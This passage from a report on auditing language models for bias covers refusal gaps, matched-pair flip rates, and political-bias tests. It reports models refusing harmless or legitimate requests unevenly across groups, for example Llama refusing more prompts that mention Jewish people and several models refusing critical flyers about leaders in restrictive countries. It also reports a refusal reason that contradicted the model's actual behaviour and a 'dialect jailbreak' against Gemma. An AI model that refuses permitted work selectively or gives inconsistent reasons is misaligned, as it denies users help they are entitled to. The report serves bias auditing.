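| First set | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 38 points | 2.15 (1.52 to 3.31) |
| Second set | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 42 points | 1.76 (1.51 to 2.07) |

The difference is larger in the second set, but the ratio is smaller. Llama refused 55% of the prompts about Americans in that set, so the ratio couldn't have exceeded 1.82 even if it had refused every prompt about North Koreans. The contrast is much starker in the number of prompts Llama answered, which was 27 about Americans and two about North Koreans.

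The original search pattern missed 20 refusals that contained a curly apostrophe, all of them replies to North Korean prompts. Without the correction, Kashif and colleagues would have counted 38 North Korean refusals instead of 58, and the ratio for the second gap would have been 1.15 instead of 1.76.

They then scored the replies for bias with seven instruments, first without the refusals and then with them. Two, Bias-Lexicon and HurtLex, are dictionaries of biased or hurtful words. A third, toxic-bert, is a classifier trained on toxic comments, and the other four are language models used as judges. The table gives the ratio of North Korean to American scores for the four instruments that produced informative ratios. For the judges, the score is the share of replies flagged as biased.

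| Instrument | First set, refusals dropped | First set, refusals included | Second set, refusals dropped | Second set, refusals included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias-Lexicon | 2.16 | 1.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| HurtLex | 0.79 | 1.18 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 judge | 2.38 | 2.03 | 6.19 | 4.88 |
| Mistral judge | 4.96 | 3.78 | No replies flagged | No replies flagged |

Of the remaining three, toxic-bert flagged no refusals, and the two Gemma judges flagged most replies of every kind.

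With three of these four instruments, including refusals made the model look less biased against North Koreans, the group it refused more often. A polite refusal contains nothing offensive, so it gets a clean score, and the North Korean average includes more of these. In the second set, the models answered 122 of 180 prompts about North Koreans and 147 of 180 about Americans. If every refusal scores zero, including refusals multiplies the ratio of the North Korean average to the American average by 122/147, or 0.83. That lowers Bias-Lexicon's ratio from 0.98 to 0.81, the figure Kashif and colleagues report.

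The HurtLex results moved in the opposite direction by accident. The software splits "can't" into "can" and "t", and HurtLex contains an entry for "can", so every refusal matched. The score also depends on length, so one match raises the score of a short refusal considerably. When Kashif and colleagues deleted that entry, the ratios with refusals included fell to 0.77 and 0.97.

A better dictionary or judge still wouldn't detect a refusal gap, because each scores one reply at a time and the gap appears only when many replies are compared. The Llama judge labelled the refusal itself a harm in 10 of the 154 cases, but it couldn't check whether the other group was treated any better. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate beside the bias score for the answers.

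Counting partial refusals would change the result again. In the first set, 28 of the 160 answers about Americans began with a disclaimer that the model was an AI, compared with 8 of the 137 about North Koreans. If an auditor counted these as refusals, the combined totals for the three models would be 48 of 180 for Americans and 51 of 180 for North Koreans, and the gap would almost disappear.

Only one small model refused, so the experiment shows that dropping refusals can hide a gap, but not how often this happens. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that interpret images and found large gaps in refusal rates in two of them. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time for Asian people and 35% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 65% for Asian people and 49% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. Kashif and colleagues also note that North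 Korean prompts may trigger caution about sanctions, which would be different from bias against a nationality.

### Neutrality or denial of service

Researchers disagree about whether a refusal counts for or against a model. Some treat it as a form of neutrality or caution. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists refusal and avoidance among its techniques for approximating political neutrality, but notes that avoidance may frustrate or confuse users. *Think Again!* (2025) holds that, in most applications, a model should ideally answer controversial questions neutrally or refuse. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silenced Biases* that fairness tests can count a refusal as a fair answer.

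Others see a refusal as withholding a service. Kashif and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues, who found that Llama 2 refused harmless prompts far more often when they contained names associated with Muslims than when they contained names associated with White people. Chehbouni and colleagues called this a quality-of-service harm. Haq and Saldías call the same idea "exclusionary harm".

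When a political request asks for the case for one side, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) counts writing it as neutral and refusing as a failure of neutrality. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) also treats fewer refusals as better. On its political requests, GPT-5.5 refused 1% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 7%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 8% and Grok 4.3 10%.

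*Clash of Languages* uses a rule that accommodates both views. Its judge compares the replies to two opposed requests, one for each side of an issue. Helping both equally or declining both equally counts as even-handed, but declining only one counts as favouring the other side. This is a sensible minimum test, because a refusal can't be neutral between two groups if the model carries out the same request for one of them. However, a model that refuses every request also passes.

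Equal refusal rates on matched requests suggest that the model treats groups neutrally, especially if it applies its stated reason for refusing consistently. A gap on harmless requests suggests that the model denies some groups help it gives to others, as does citing a rule for one group that it ignores for others. A gap could still reflect a real difference in risk, which an auditor can check by varying the source of the risk while keeping the group the same.

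### Harmless and harmful requests

Refusing a harmless request leaves the user without help, but refusing to write abuse about a group protects that group. On prompts that request such abuse, the group with the lower refusal rate is therefore worse off.

Rewriting hate speech in polite language is a harmless task that often looks harmful. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on it and found refusal rates from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the source of the sentences. Rates were highest for a dataset with many names of social groups. The paper suggests that these names make models overestimate the harm, but the datasets may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the names.

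Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos, compared with 8.6% of harmless prompts overall. In one case, the older Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a message whose writer was proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Khorramrouz and Levy wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why members of a group shouldn't hold important jobs. They inserted each of 41 groups into every template and sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

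| Attribute | Refused most often | Refused least often |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Mexican | American, Canadian, French |
| Gender | Transgender men and women | Men, women |
| Religion | Jewish | Taoist |

These are overall patterns, and individual models differed. GPT-4o showed no statistically significant difference by gender. The sexual orientation with the most refusals varied by model, although all three models complied most often when the target was heterosexual people. The researchers ran each prompt only once, but 800 templates per group are enough for fairly precise refusal rates.

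Khorramrouz and Levy call this "selective refusal bias". Here models protect marginalised groups more, the reverse of the pattern in which a model denies them harmless help. One could defend some of the difference by arguing that abuse does more damage to groups that already face discrimination, but that doesn't explain why a model should agree to demean French people at all.

An audit that mixes harmless and harmful requests can't separate refusals that block legitimate requests from refusals that prevent harm. Across the 21 models in Al Hasan and Biswas's study, how often a model refused harmless prompts had almost no correlation with how often it complied harmfully with toxic ones (*r* = −0.03). In one test, Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 12% of toxic ones.

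### Requests to criticise political leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) contains evidence for both interpretations of a refusal. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content. Meta funds the Board through a trust, and one of the ten models the Board tested was Meta's.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising authority (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). For each place it named four targets, such as the head of state or the government, and gave every model seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times. It sent the prompts in English from an Australian internet address and received 13,524 replies.

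| Request | Refusal rate, restrictive places | Refusal rate, permissive places |
|---|---|---|
| Write a critical flyer or limerick | 34% | 14% |
| Give a yes-or-no opinion | 41% | 41% |
| Justify violence or satirise it | 92% | 94% |

The Board defined refusal broadly to include flyers that praised their target and balanced discussions that never gave a yes or no answer. Its automated classifiers agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate test sample.

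The opinion requests fit the neutrality reading fairly well, since the models often declined but, on average, did so equally for both kinds of place. Two models had sizeable gaps in opposite directions, which offset each other in the average. The flyers and limericks fit that reading much less well, and the models again differed widely.

| Model | Refusal rate for flyers and limericks, restrictive places | Refusal rate for flyers and limericks, permissive places |
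|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 35% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30% | 1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The Board's statistical model, which allows for differences between models, places and targets, estimates that the odds of refusal are 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places. The raw refusal rates differ by a factor of 2.4. Odds are refusals divided by answers, so the estimate doesn't mean that models refused 8.6 times as often. The interval around 8.6 is wide, from 2.75 to 27.1, as one might expect with only ten places.

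Some models' outputs contradicted the reasons given for their refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer criticising Xi Jinping, and the reason stated in one reply was that it couldn't criticise any political leader in a protest context. The model produced all five flyers criticising Donald Trump and all five criticising King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation is not reliable evidence of what caused its behaviour. The inconsistency still counts against reading these refusals as a neutral policy on political leaders.

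Caution about the user's safety remains a possible explanation. The flyer prompt mentions a protest in the country concerned, so a model might respond as if the user is there and could be arrested. Several refusals cited local laws or personal risk. The Board emphasises that it sent the requests from Australia, where such flyers are legal, but the prompt didn't include this information. Stating the user's location would have tested this explanation more directly.

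Legal risk can't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political speech. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwanese targets, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. The Board warns of "censorship-by-proxy", in which models extend restrictive speech laws to users elsewhere, but says it can't determine the cause.

### Questions about Chinese politics

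Pan and Xu compared models from different countries on the same questions, so the refusal gap they measured is between models. They asked 145 questions about Chinese politics, drawn from events censored on social media, human rights reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. Each model answered the questions in 100 separate conversations, in a random order each time. Earlier answers in a conversation could influence later ones.

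BaiChuan refused 60% of the questions when they were asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China, all versions of GPT or Llama, refused between 0% and 2.8%. All the models date from 2023 or 2025.

Pan and Xu tested explanations other than government censorship for the gap in refusal rates between Chinese and other models. If Chinese training text were responsible, the language of the prompt should matter most. Models did refuse more often in Chinese than in English, but that difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. If weaker technology or different customers were responsible, the gap should be just as large on less sensitive questions, but it was much smaller on the 30 they tested. ChatGLM had the lowest refusal rate of the Chinese models and was the only one of them released before China's rules on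 generative AI took effect in August 2023. Pan and Xu say these comparisons don't prove that regulation caused the refusals, and that ChatGLM's academic origins might also explain its lower rate.

Like refusals, inaccurate replies kept information from users, but they count as answers in a refusal rate. About 22% of DeepSeek's replies were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

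## Group sensitivity: how answers move when only the group changes

A refusal gap can show that a model answers one group less often, while group sensitivity is how much the answers it does give differ between groups. Auditors measure group sensitivity with matched pairs of prompts that are identical except for the detail identifying the group.

### Flip rate and signed gap

Suppose an auditor has 100 loan applications and writes each in two versions, one for an applicant from group X and one for an applicant from group Y. The model approves or rejects every version. A pair flips if the model approves one version and rejects the other. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only X gets the loan, *c* the number in which only Y does, and *n* the number of pairs, then:

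flip rate = (*b* + *c*)/*n*

signed gap = (*b* − *c*)/*n*

The table applies these formulas to three invented models.

| Model | Only X approved | Only Y approved | Same answer | Flip rate | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | 80 | 20% | 0 |
| Second | 15 | 5 | 80 | 20% | 10 points towards X |
| Third | 6 | 0 | 94 | 6% | 6 points towards X |

The first model changes its decision on 20 of the 100 applications depending on which group is named. It approves equal numbers from both groups, so a regulator comparing approval rates would miss these changes. The third model changes its answer far less often, but always to Y's disadvantage.

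The signed gap measures harm to a group as a whole, which builds up over many decisions, while the flip rate measures harm to individuals whose result depends on something that should be irrelevant. A person refused a loan for belonging to Y isn't helped by the model refusing someone else for belonging to X.

A signed gap of zero can also hide two biases that cancel out. If half the applications were for business loans and half for student loans, all ten flips towards X might be among the business loans and all ten towards Y among the student loans. Calculating the signed gap separately for each type of loan would then show a gap of 20 points towards X for business loans and 20 points towards Y for student loans.

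Some flips happen by chance, so a flip rate needs to be compared with the noise floor, the flip rate between runs of the identical prompt. Chance flips tend to cancel out in the signed gap, so the signed gap is easier to interpret when an audit has few repeated runs.

The 95% interval for the signed gap is the gap ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*. For the second model it runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. Matching makes this interval narrower. If that model approved both versions of 50 applications, its approval rates would be 65% for X and 55% for Y. Treating these as results from two unrelated samples would give an interval from about −3.5 to 23.5 points, which includes zero. McNemar's test is a significance test based on the same information. It excludes pairs with matching answers and tests whether the flips divide evenly between the two directions.

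### More than two groups, and numeric answers

With *k* groups there are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so four groups give six comparisons and eight give 28. Averaging the flip rates of all the pairs gives a figure that does not grow just because there are more groups, whereas the share of cases in which any two versions differ does grow, even when the group has no effect on the answers. For example, if a model approves each version with a probability of 0.9, independently each time, two versions will differ in 18% of cases, and at least two of eight versions will differ in 57%.

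Both scores have close equivalents for numeric answers, such as a pain rating or a salary. The signed gap becomes the average difference between the two versions, and the flip rate becomes the average absolute difference, which ignores direction. If a model rates a woman's pain two points higher than a man's in half the cases and two points lower in the rest, the average difference is 0 and the average absolute difference is 2.

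In *Beyond the Binary*, Huang, Shamim and colleagues compared the insurance payouts that six models gave to four gender groups. Each model received 1,388 vehicle claims, each with a photograph of the accident and details of the vehicle. The claimant's gender was listed as Male, Female, Non-binary or Not Specified. Some versions also gave a name, a short account of the accident, or both, which made 16 versions of every claim and 133,248 evaluations in total. Each model decided whether the claim was eligible, how severe the damage was and how much to pay.

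Six pairs of gender values, four prompt formats, three outcomes and six models give 432 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about 22 of these would look significant by chance. Huang and colleagues therefore corrected each set of 24 comparisons with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false findings. Nine differences remained significant.

| Model | Prompt included | Favoured | Over | Gap |
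|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not Specified | Female | $157 |
| GPT-4o | Name and account | Not Specified | Non-binary | $142 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Male | $147 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Female | $288 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Not Specified | Non-binary | $242 |
| GPT-4o | Name only | Male | Female | $128 |
| GPT-4o | Account only | Non-binary | Male | $236 |
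| GPT-5 | Name only | Not Specified | Male | $136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Account only | Non-binary | Not Specified | 1.7 points (eligibility) |

Gemini 3 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Sonnet had no significant differences. Eight of the nine findings involve Non-binary or Not Specified claimants. An audit that compared only men and women, using the prompt with the most information, would have found no significant differences in any of the six models.

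The design can't establish that undisclosed gender caused the higher payments, because each gender value had only one name. Every Not Specified claimant was called Taylor, every man James, every woman Mary and every Non-binary claimant Alex. The advantage GPT-4o gave Not Specified claimants was no longer significant once the researchers removed the names, as one would expect if the name Taylor had caused it. Using several names for each gender value would have separated the effect of gender from that of the name, as it did in the pain-management audit.

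The single findings for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also weak evidence. Even if all six models were unbiased, each set of 24 comparisons would have roughly a 5% chance of a false finding after the correction, so about one of the 18 sets would produce one. GPT-4o's seven findings are much harder to attribute to chance.

Average gaps also don't show how much the payments for individual claims moved. GPT-5's $136 gap had a *p*-value of 0.0006, which implies the differences for individual claims had a standard deviation of about $1,500. A few claims switching between eligible and ineligible could account for much of that spread. Some of the spread must be chance, since each model assessed each version only once at its default temperature.

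### Open answers graded by a judge

Auditors convert each open-ended reply into scores, usually with a second language model as the judge, and then calculate the signed gap in those scores. They don't use a flip rate based on exact wording because two open-ended replies almost never match word for word, so the rate would be close to 100% for any model.

Si, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harsher on Male?*, used this method to test whether models judge men and women differently for the same bad behaviour. Their test, GAMA-Bench, contains 1,298 scenarios in which the user admits to something such as taking money from a shared project and asks whether it was reasonable. Each scenario has two versions, one beginning "I am a man" and the other "I am a woman". Several language models wrote the scenarios without mentioning gender, other models reviewed them, and people removed the unsuitable ones.

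The researchers gave both versions to ten models. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro, counted the condemning and sympathetic words in each reply, and rated how serious the reply made the behaviour seem, how much sympathy and lecturing it contained, and whether it put all the blame on the user. In conflicts between couples, replies to men contained on average 3.3 more condemning words and 1.3 fewer sympathetic ones. The share of replies that put all the blame on the user was 23 percentage points higher for men. In public conflicts, such as workplace disputes, that gap was 6 points.

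| Model | Couples: men fully blamed | Couples: women fully blamed | Public: men fully blamed | Public: women fully blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 90% | 68% | 78% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 67% | 61% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85% | 61% | 71% | 66% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 77% | 39% | 71% | 68% |
| Kimi-2.5 | 96% | 88% | 84% | 83% |

In the couples' scenarios, changing the user from a man to a woman also changes the partner from a girlfriend to a boyfriend. The larger gap in these scenarios could therefore come from harshness towards men, protectiveness towards women as victims, or both. Including same-sex couples would have helped to separate the two effects. In the public scenarios only the user's gender changes, so the smaller gaps there are better evidence of how models treat the person who did wrong.

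Among the five kinds of conflict between couples, the gap in full blame between men and women was smallest for minor violence, at 19 points, and largest for invasions of privacy, at 26. This pattern doesn't fit very well with the argument that harsher replies to men are justified because their violence tends to be more dangerous to their partners. However, the gap in condemning words was largest for minor violence, so physical danger may explain part of the difference in tone.

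The judge could also create a gap if it had the bias it was supposed to measure. Si and colleagues repeated the scoring with GPT-5.4 and found a gap in the same direction in 97.5% of 120 comparisons. That rules out a quirk of one judge, but both judges could share a bias, so the human check is more informative. Three annotators compared 200 pairs of replies without being told the user's gender, and the original judge agreed with their majority on 76% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the measure.

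Each model answered each prompt only once, so a difference in any single scenario could be chance.

### Stating or implying the group

Auditors usually signal the user's group with a single cue, such as an explicit label, a name, a dialect or earlier messages, and treat the result as the model's response to the group itself. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tests this assumption with 14.8 million prompts.

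They started with 501 requests for advice about health, salaries and the law. One asked whether to see a doctor about two days of unexplained weight loss. The researchers chose questions whose correct answers didn't depend on race or gender, expanded them into thousands of variants, and signalled the user's race in four ways:

- A name, such as Tyrone, in a line presented as the chatbot's memory of the user.
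- An explicit label in the same kind of line, such as "User is a Black male".
- A request rewritten in African American Vernacular English, a dialect associated with Black Americans.
- An earlier conversation between a chatbot and a real person from the group.

The memory line follows a test OpenAI released in 2024, in which Eloundou and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT replied differently to the same request when only the user's name changed.

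For each request, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far a cue moved the model's answer from the one it gave without a cue. They then correlated the shifts caused by two cues across requests. A correlation of 1 means the shifts rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Cues compared, same race | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
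| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | 0.70 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

Answers had an average correlation of 0.66 between two cues for the same race, but a correlation of 0.98 between Black and White users when the type of cue was the same. The answers therefore depended more on how the prompt signalled race than on which race it signalled.

These correlations measure agreement only approximately. Every movement is measured from the same no-cue answer, so chance variation in that answer raises the correlations. The dialect results are also noisier than the name results, because each request had only one dialect version while the name results average over 200 names per list. That noise could explain some of the dialect results' low correlation with the others.

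The choice of cue also changed the direction of the measured bias. The researchers compared outcomes for Black and White users in nine combinations of model and task, using Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. In eight of them, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured White users, with 95% intervals that didn't overlap. Gender cues also produced opposite results in eight of the nine combinations. An audit with a single cue would have contradicted the majority of cues in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. Results from names rarely differed from the majority, perhaps partly because that majority could include three name lists with nearly identical effects.

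The results are inconsistent partly because models often don't connect an implied cue with the group. When asked to infer the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99% of the time from explicit labels, but only 9% to 36% of the time from names, depending on the list of names, about 10% from dialect, and under 2% from earlier conversations. A small gap between answers for Black and White names may therefore mean only that the model didn't infer race. That result is still relevant if real users reveal their race in the same way.

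Cues also change parts of the prompt that are unrelated to the group. An earlier conversation makes the prompt longer and adds its own topic, and dialect changes the grammar of the request. OLMo never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet it had the largest dialect gaps of the three models, so it must have responded to the wording itself. People who write in that dialect would still get different advice. Tonneau and colleagues recommend using several realistic cues and reporting each result separately, along with the range across them, because a single average would hide the differences between cues.

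### Dialect compared with a stated profile

An auditor can easily credit a dialect with an effect that has another cause, as the sentence-completion test by Haq and Saldías illustrates. Gemma gave evasive replies to 630 of 2,219 prompts when the user self-described as Black. The number fell to 116 when the instruction was in African American Vernacular English and didn't mention race. Haq and Saldías call this a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training, but the drop could also come from leaving out the mention of race.

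The control prompts suggest that removing the profile was enough to cause most of the drop. With a plain instruction in standard English and no profile, Gemma evaded the task 95 times, slightly fewer than with the dialect. The profile also described the user as a sales executive who needed help, which may have made a conversational reply more likely. With Singlish, a Singaporean form of English, however, Gemma evaded the task 16 times, fewer than in the control.

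The wording of completed answers also changed. When the prompt concerned the politician Jesse Jackson Jr., replies to users with a stated Black or Singaporean profile mentioned "legal trouble", while replies to the dialect prompts mentioned his conviction and prison sentence. Across all the prompts, stated profiles produced slightly less negative text than the White profile, and dialect produced slightly more than standard English. The largest of these differences was 0.016 on a measure based on a probability from 0 to 1, so most users probably wouldn't notice it. The researchers wrote the dialect instructions with help from a language model, so real speakers might get different results.

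Other studies disagree about whether stating or implying identity leads to more bias. Haq and Saldías describe earlier work by Hofmann and colleagues in which models expressed fairly positive stereotypes about African Americans when race was stated, but negative ones when only dialect implied it. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports the reverse for German, where telling the model that someone spoke a dialect increased bias more than using the dialect did. An auditor can't assume that either method will always show more bias.

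### OpenAI's political-bias test

AI companies test for political bias with related methods, varying the political slant of the request instead of the group. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 US political and cultural topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A neutral question about immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests, while the most conservative version includes the claim that the country is being invaded.

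A grader model, GPT-5 thinking, scores each reply from 0 to 1 on five kinds of bias:

- Dismissing the user's viewpoint.
- Amplifying the user's political stance.
- Presenting political opinions as the model's own.
- Covering only one side when several legitimate views exist.
- Refusing a political question without a valid reason.

OpenAI reports worst-case scores of 0.138 for its o3 model and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. Even the example answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero. Bias was lowest on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and strongly liberal questions increased it more than strongly conservative ones did.

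These questions aren't strictly matched pairs. The mildly liberal immigration question is about why conservatives oppose immigrants coming across the southern border, and the mildly conservative one is about the costs of an open border. They need different answers, so a difference between their scores could come from the slant or the subject. The overall score also has no direction, so it is more like a flip rate than a signed gap.

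OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies to real users show any political bias. That figure depends on how often people discuss politics. If 5% of replies concerned politics, 0.01% of all replies would be 0.2% of the political ones. For comparison, Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) says that about 5.75% of US conversations on its consumer app touch on politics, public policy or social issues.

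OpenAI wrote the questions and the scoring rules, and used one of its models to grade its other models. The company checked the grader against its reference answers, but its published account does not include how often the grader agreed with human graders.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

The test in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) is closer to a matched-pair audit. It has 1,350 pairs of requests, such as a request for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the same request for Republican health policy. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including essays, stories and jokes.

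The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scores three things separately. A pair counts as even-handed if the model gives both sides similarly helpful and detailed replies. The opposing-perspectives score measures how often replies acknowledge the other side, and the refusal score measures how often the model declines. The separation matters because a model could write equally one-sided essays for both parties, which would be even-handed but include few opposing views.

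| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies with opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Not stated | Not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

An even-handedness score doesn't show which party a model favours. Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, which means about 80 pairs failed. If the same party got the better reply in all of them, the signed gap would be 6 points, and if the failures were split equally between the parties, it would be zero. Publishing which party got the better reply in each failed pair would let readers distinguish these cases.

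Anthropic wrote the prompts, trained two of the six models and used one of them as the grader. It also gave its own models standing instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Anthropic says these instructions can make an appreciable difference, so the ranking partly reflects how the models were configured.

The choice of grader seems to matter less, at least for most models. GPT-5 agreed with Sonnet 4.5's judgement of even-handedness on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. The two model graders disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. It is hard to decide whether such a reply is even-handed, just as it is hard to decide whether an evasive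 reply counts as a refusal.

Newer Claude models score higher on political even-handedness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes it as slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Opus 5. In October 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a website that describes itself as machine-run, checked five Anthropic pages and found that none gave the number of pairs, the grader or an interval for that result. With scores this close to the maximum, the test no longer distinguishes well between good models.

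The site also ran its own test on 36 new pairs rather than repeating Anthropic's test. Of its two judges from outside Anthropic, Qwen3.8-27B passed Sonnet 5.5 on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while Gemini 3.8 Flash passed each model on 35. The 95% intervals extend as low as 82%, so the results are compatible with both Anthropic's 99% and a considerably lower score.

Repeating individual requests gave clearer evidence about another model, GPT-6 Luna. It refused the Republican version of a request for an email involving a neighbour in seven of ten runs, and the Democratic version in one of ten. If both versions had the same refusal rate, a difference that large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But this result covers a single request, so The Stochastic Parrot would need many more pairs to establish whether the model generally treats Republican requests worse.

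## Run-to-run variability and the noise floor

A flip rate between groups is hard to interpret without the noise floor, which is the flip rate between runs of the identical prompt. The noise floor depends on the model, its settings and the decision it has to make.

### Sources of variation

The most familiar source of run-to-run variability is the random draw of each token. Setting the temperature to zero removes that draw but doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the probabilities can vary slightly. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Inside a language model, the order can depend on how many chips share the work and which other requests the server is processing. When two tokens are almost equally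 likely, a rounding difference can change which one the software picks.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran a set of invented medical cases at temperature zero. On their own computer, three of four small models made the same decisions every time, while Phi-3 Mini's decisions differed in 2.7% of comparisons between runs. Decisions from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, accessed through the hosting company Groq, differed in 2.3% of comparisons, compared with about 10% at temperature 1. Over 400 requests, Groq returned 48 different server configuration codes, so the setup probably changed between requests. Some software avoids rounding differences between runs, but it is slower.

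Temperature zero also changes what an audit measures. Suppose a model answers with a single token, and at normal settings it approves a loan 90% of the time for group X and 80% for group Y. At temperature zero it approves both groups every time, and the gap disappears. If the probabilities were 51% and 49%, it would approve every loan for group X and none for group Y, turning a two-point gap into a 100-point one. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore recommend auditing a system at the settings its users get.

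The serving setup can affect results at any temperature. In their pain audit, Young and Matthews ran Google's Gemma 3 12B both as a compressed copy on their own computer and at higher precision through a commercial service. The commercial version recommended the high opioid dose about 25 percentage points more often. The two versions also differed in software and prompt format, so compression may not have been the cause. An auditor who switched between them partway through an audit could still mistake the difference for bias.

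Companies can also update a hosted model without changing its name. If an auditor tests one group in March and another in April, the effect of an update in between could look like a difference between the groups. Mixing the groups' prompts in random order prevents this, and recording the time of each request helps reveal a change.

When a second model codes open answers, it adds variation because it may give the same reply different scores. An auditor can measure this variation by having the second model score each saved reply twice. Audits that read decisions from fixed fields, as both of these medical studies did, avoid the problem.

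### Three measures of variability

The simplest measure of run-to-run variability is disagreement, the share of pairs of runs that give different answers. Ten runs of one prompt form 45 pairs. If the model approves a loan in eight runs and rejects it in two, 16 of those pairs differ, so disagreement is 36%. The noise floor is the average disagreement over all the cases.

Auditors can also measure how much a whole score varies across batches. They run the full set of prompts several times, calculate the score for each batch, and report the range or standard deviation. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (Gamboa, Feng and Lee, 2026) did this with a Filipino version of BBQ, because earlier BBQ studies had run each prompt only once. It used 50 batches, each with a different seed. A score of 1 means every answer matched the stereotype, −1 means every answer went against it, and 0 means no lean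 either way.

For the stereotype that women are more emotional than men, scores from single batches ranged from −1.00 to 1.00 across two models. The average was 0.57 for Llama-SEA-LION v2 and 0.22 for SeaLLMs v3. An auditor who ran only one batch could have reported a strong stereotype, its opposite or no bias.

Each stereotype had at least eight prompts, so a score of −1.00 requires all eight or more answers to go against the stereotype. If the answers were independent, this would be very unlikely for models that favour the stereotype on average. Using one seed for a whole batch may have made its answers correlated. Averaging 50 batches reduces the random error by a factor of about seven, the square root of 50.

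A flip rate can also vary by batch. Harada (2026), in *Simulating Lay Health-Seeking Behavior with LLM Personas and Illness Vignettes*, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash what a fictional person would do about an illness, describing the person in two ways. In three batches of the same 24 pairs, the two descriptions led to different actions in 0, 2 and 11 pairs. A spread that wide is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0002). Harada didn't keep records of the model's settings, so the setup may have changed between batches.

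In an earlier test, Harada ran both descriptions in one shared context, and all 40 pairs matched. The model may have repeated its earlier answers, which were still in the context. Repeated runs measure variability only if each one starts in a new context.

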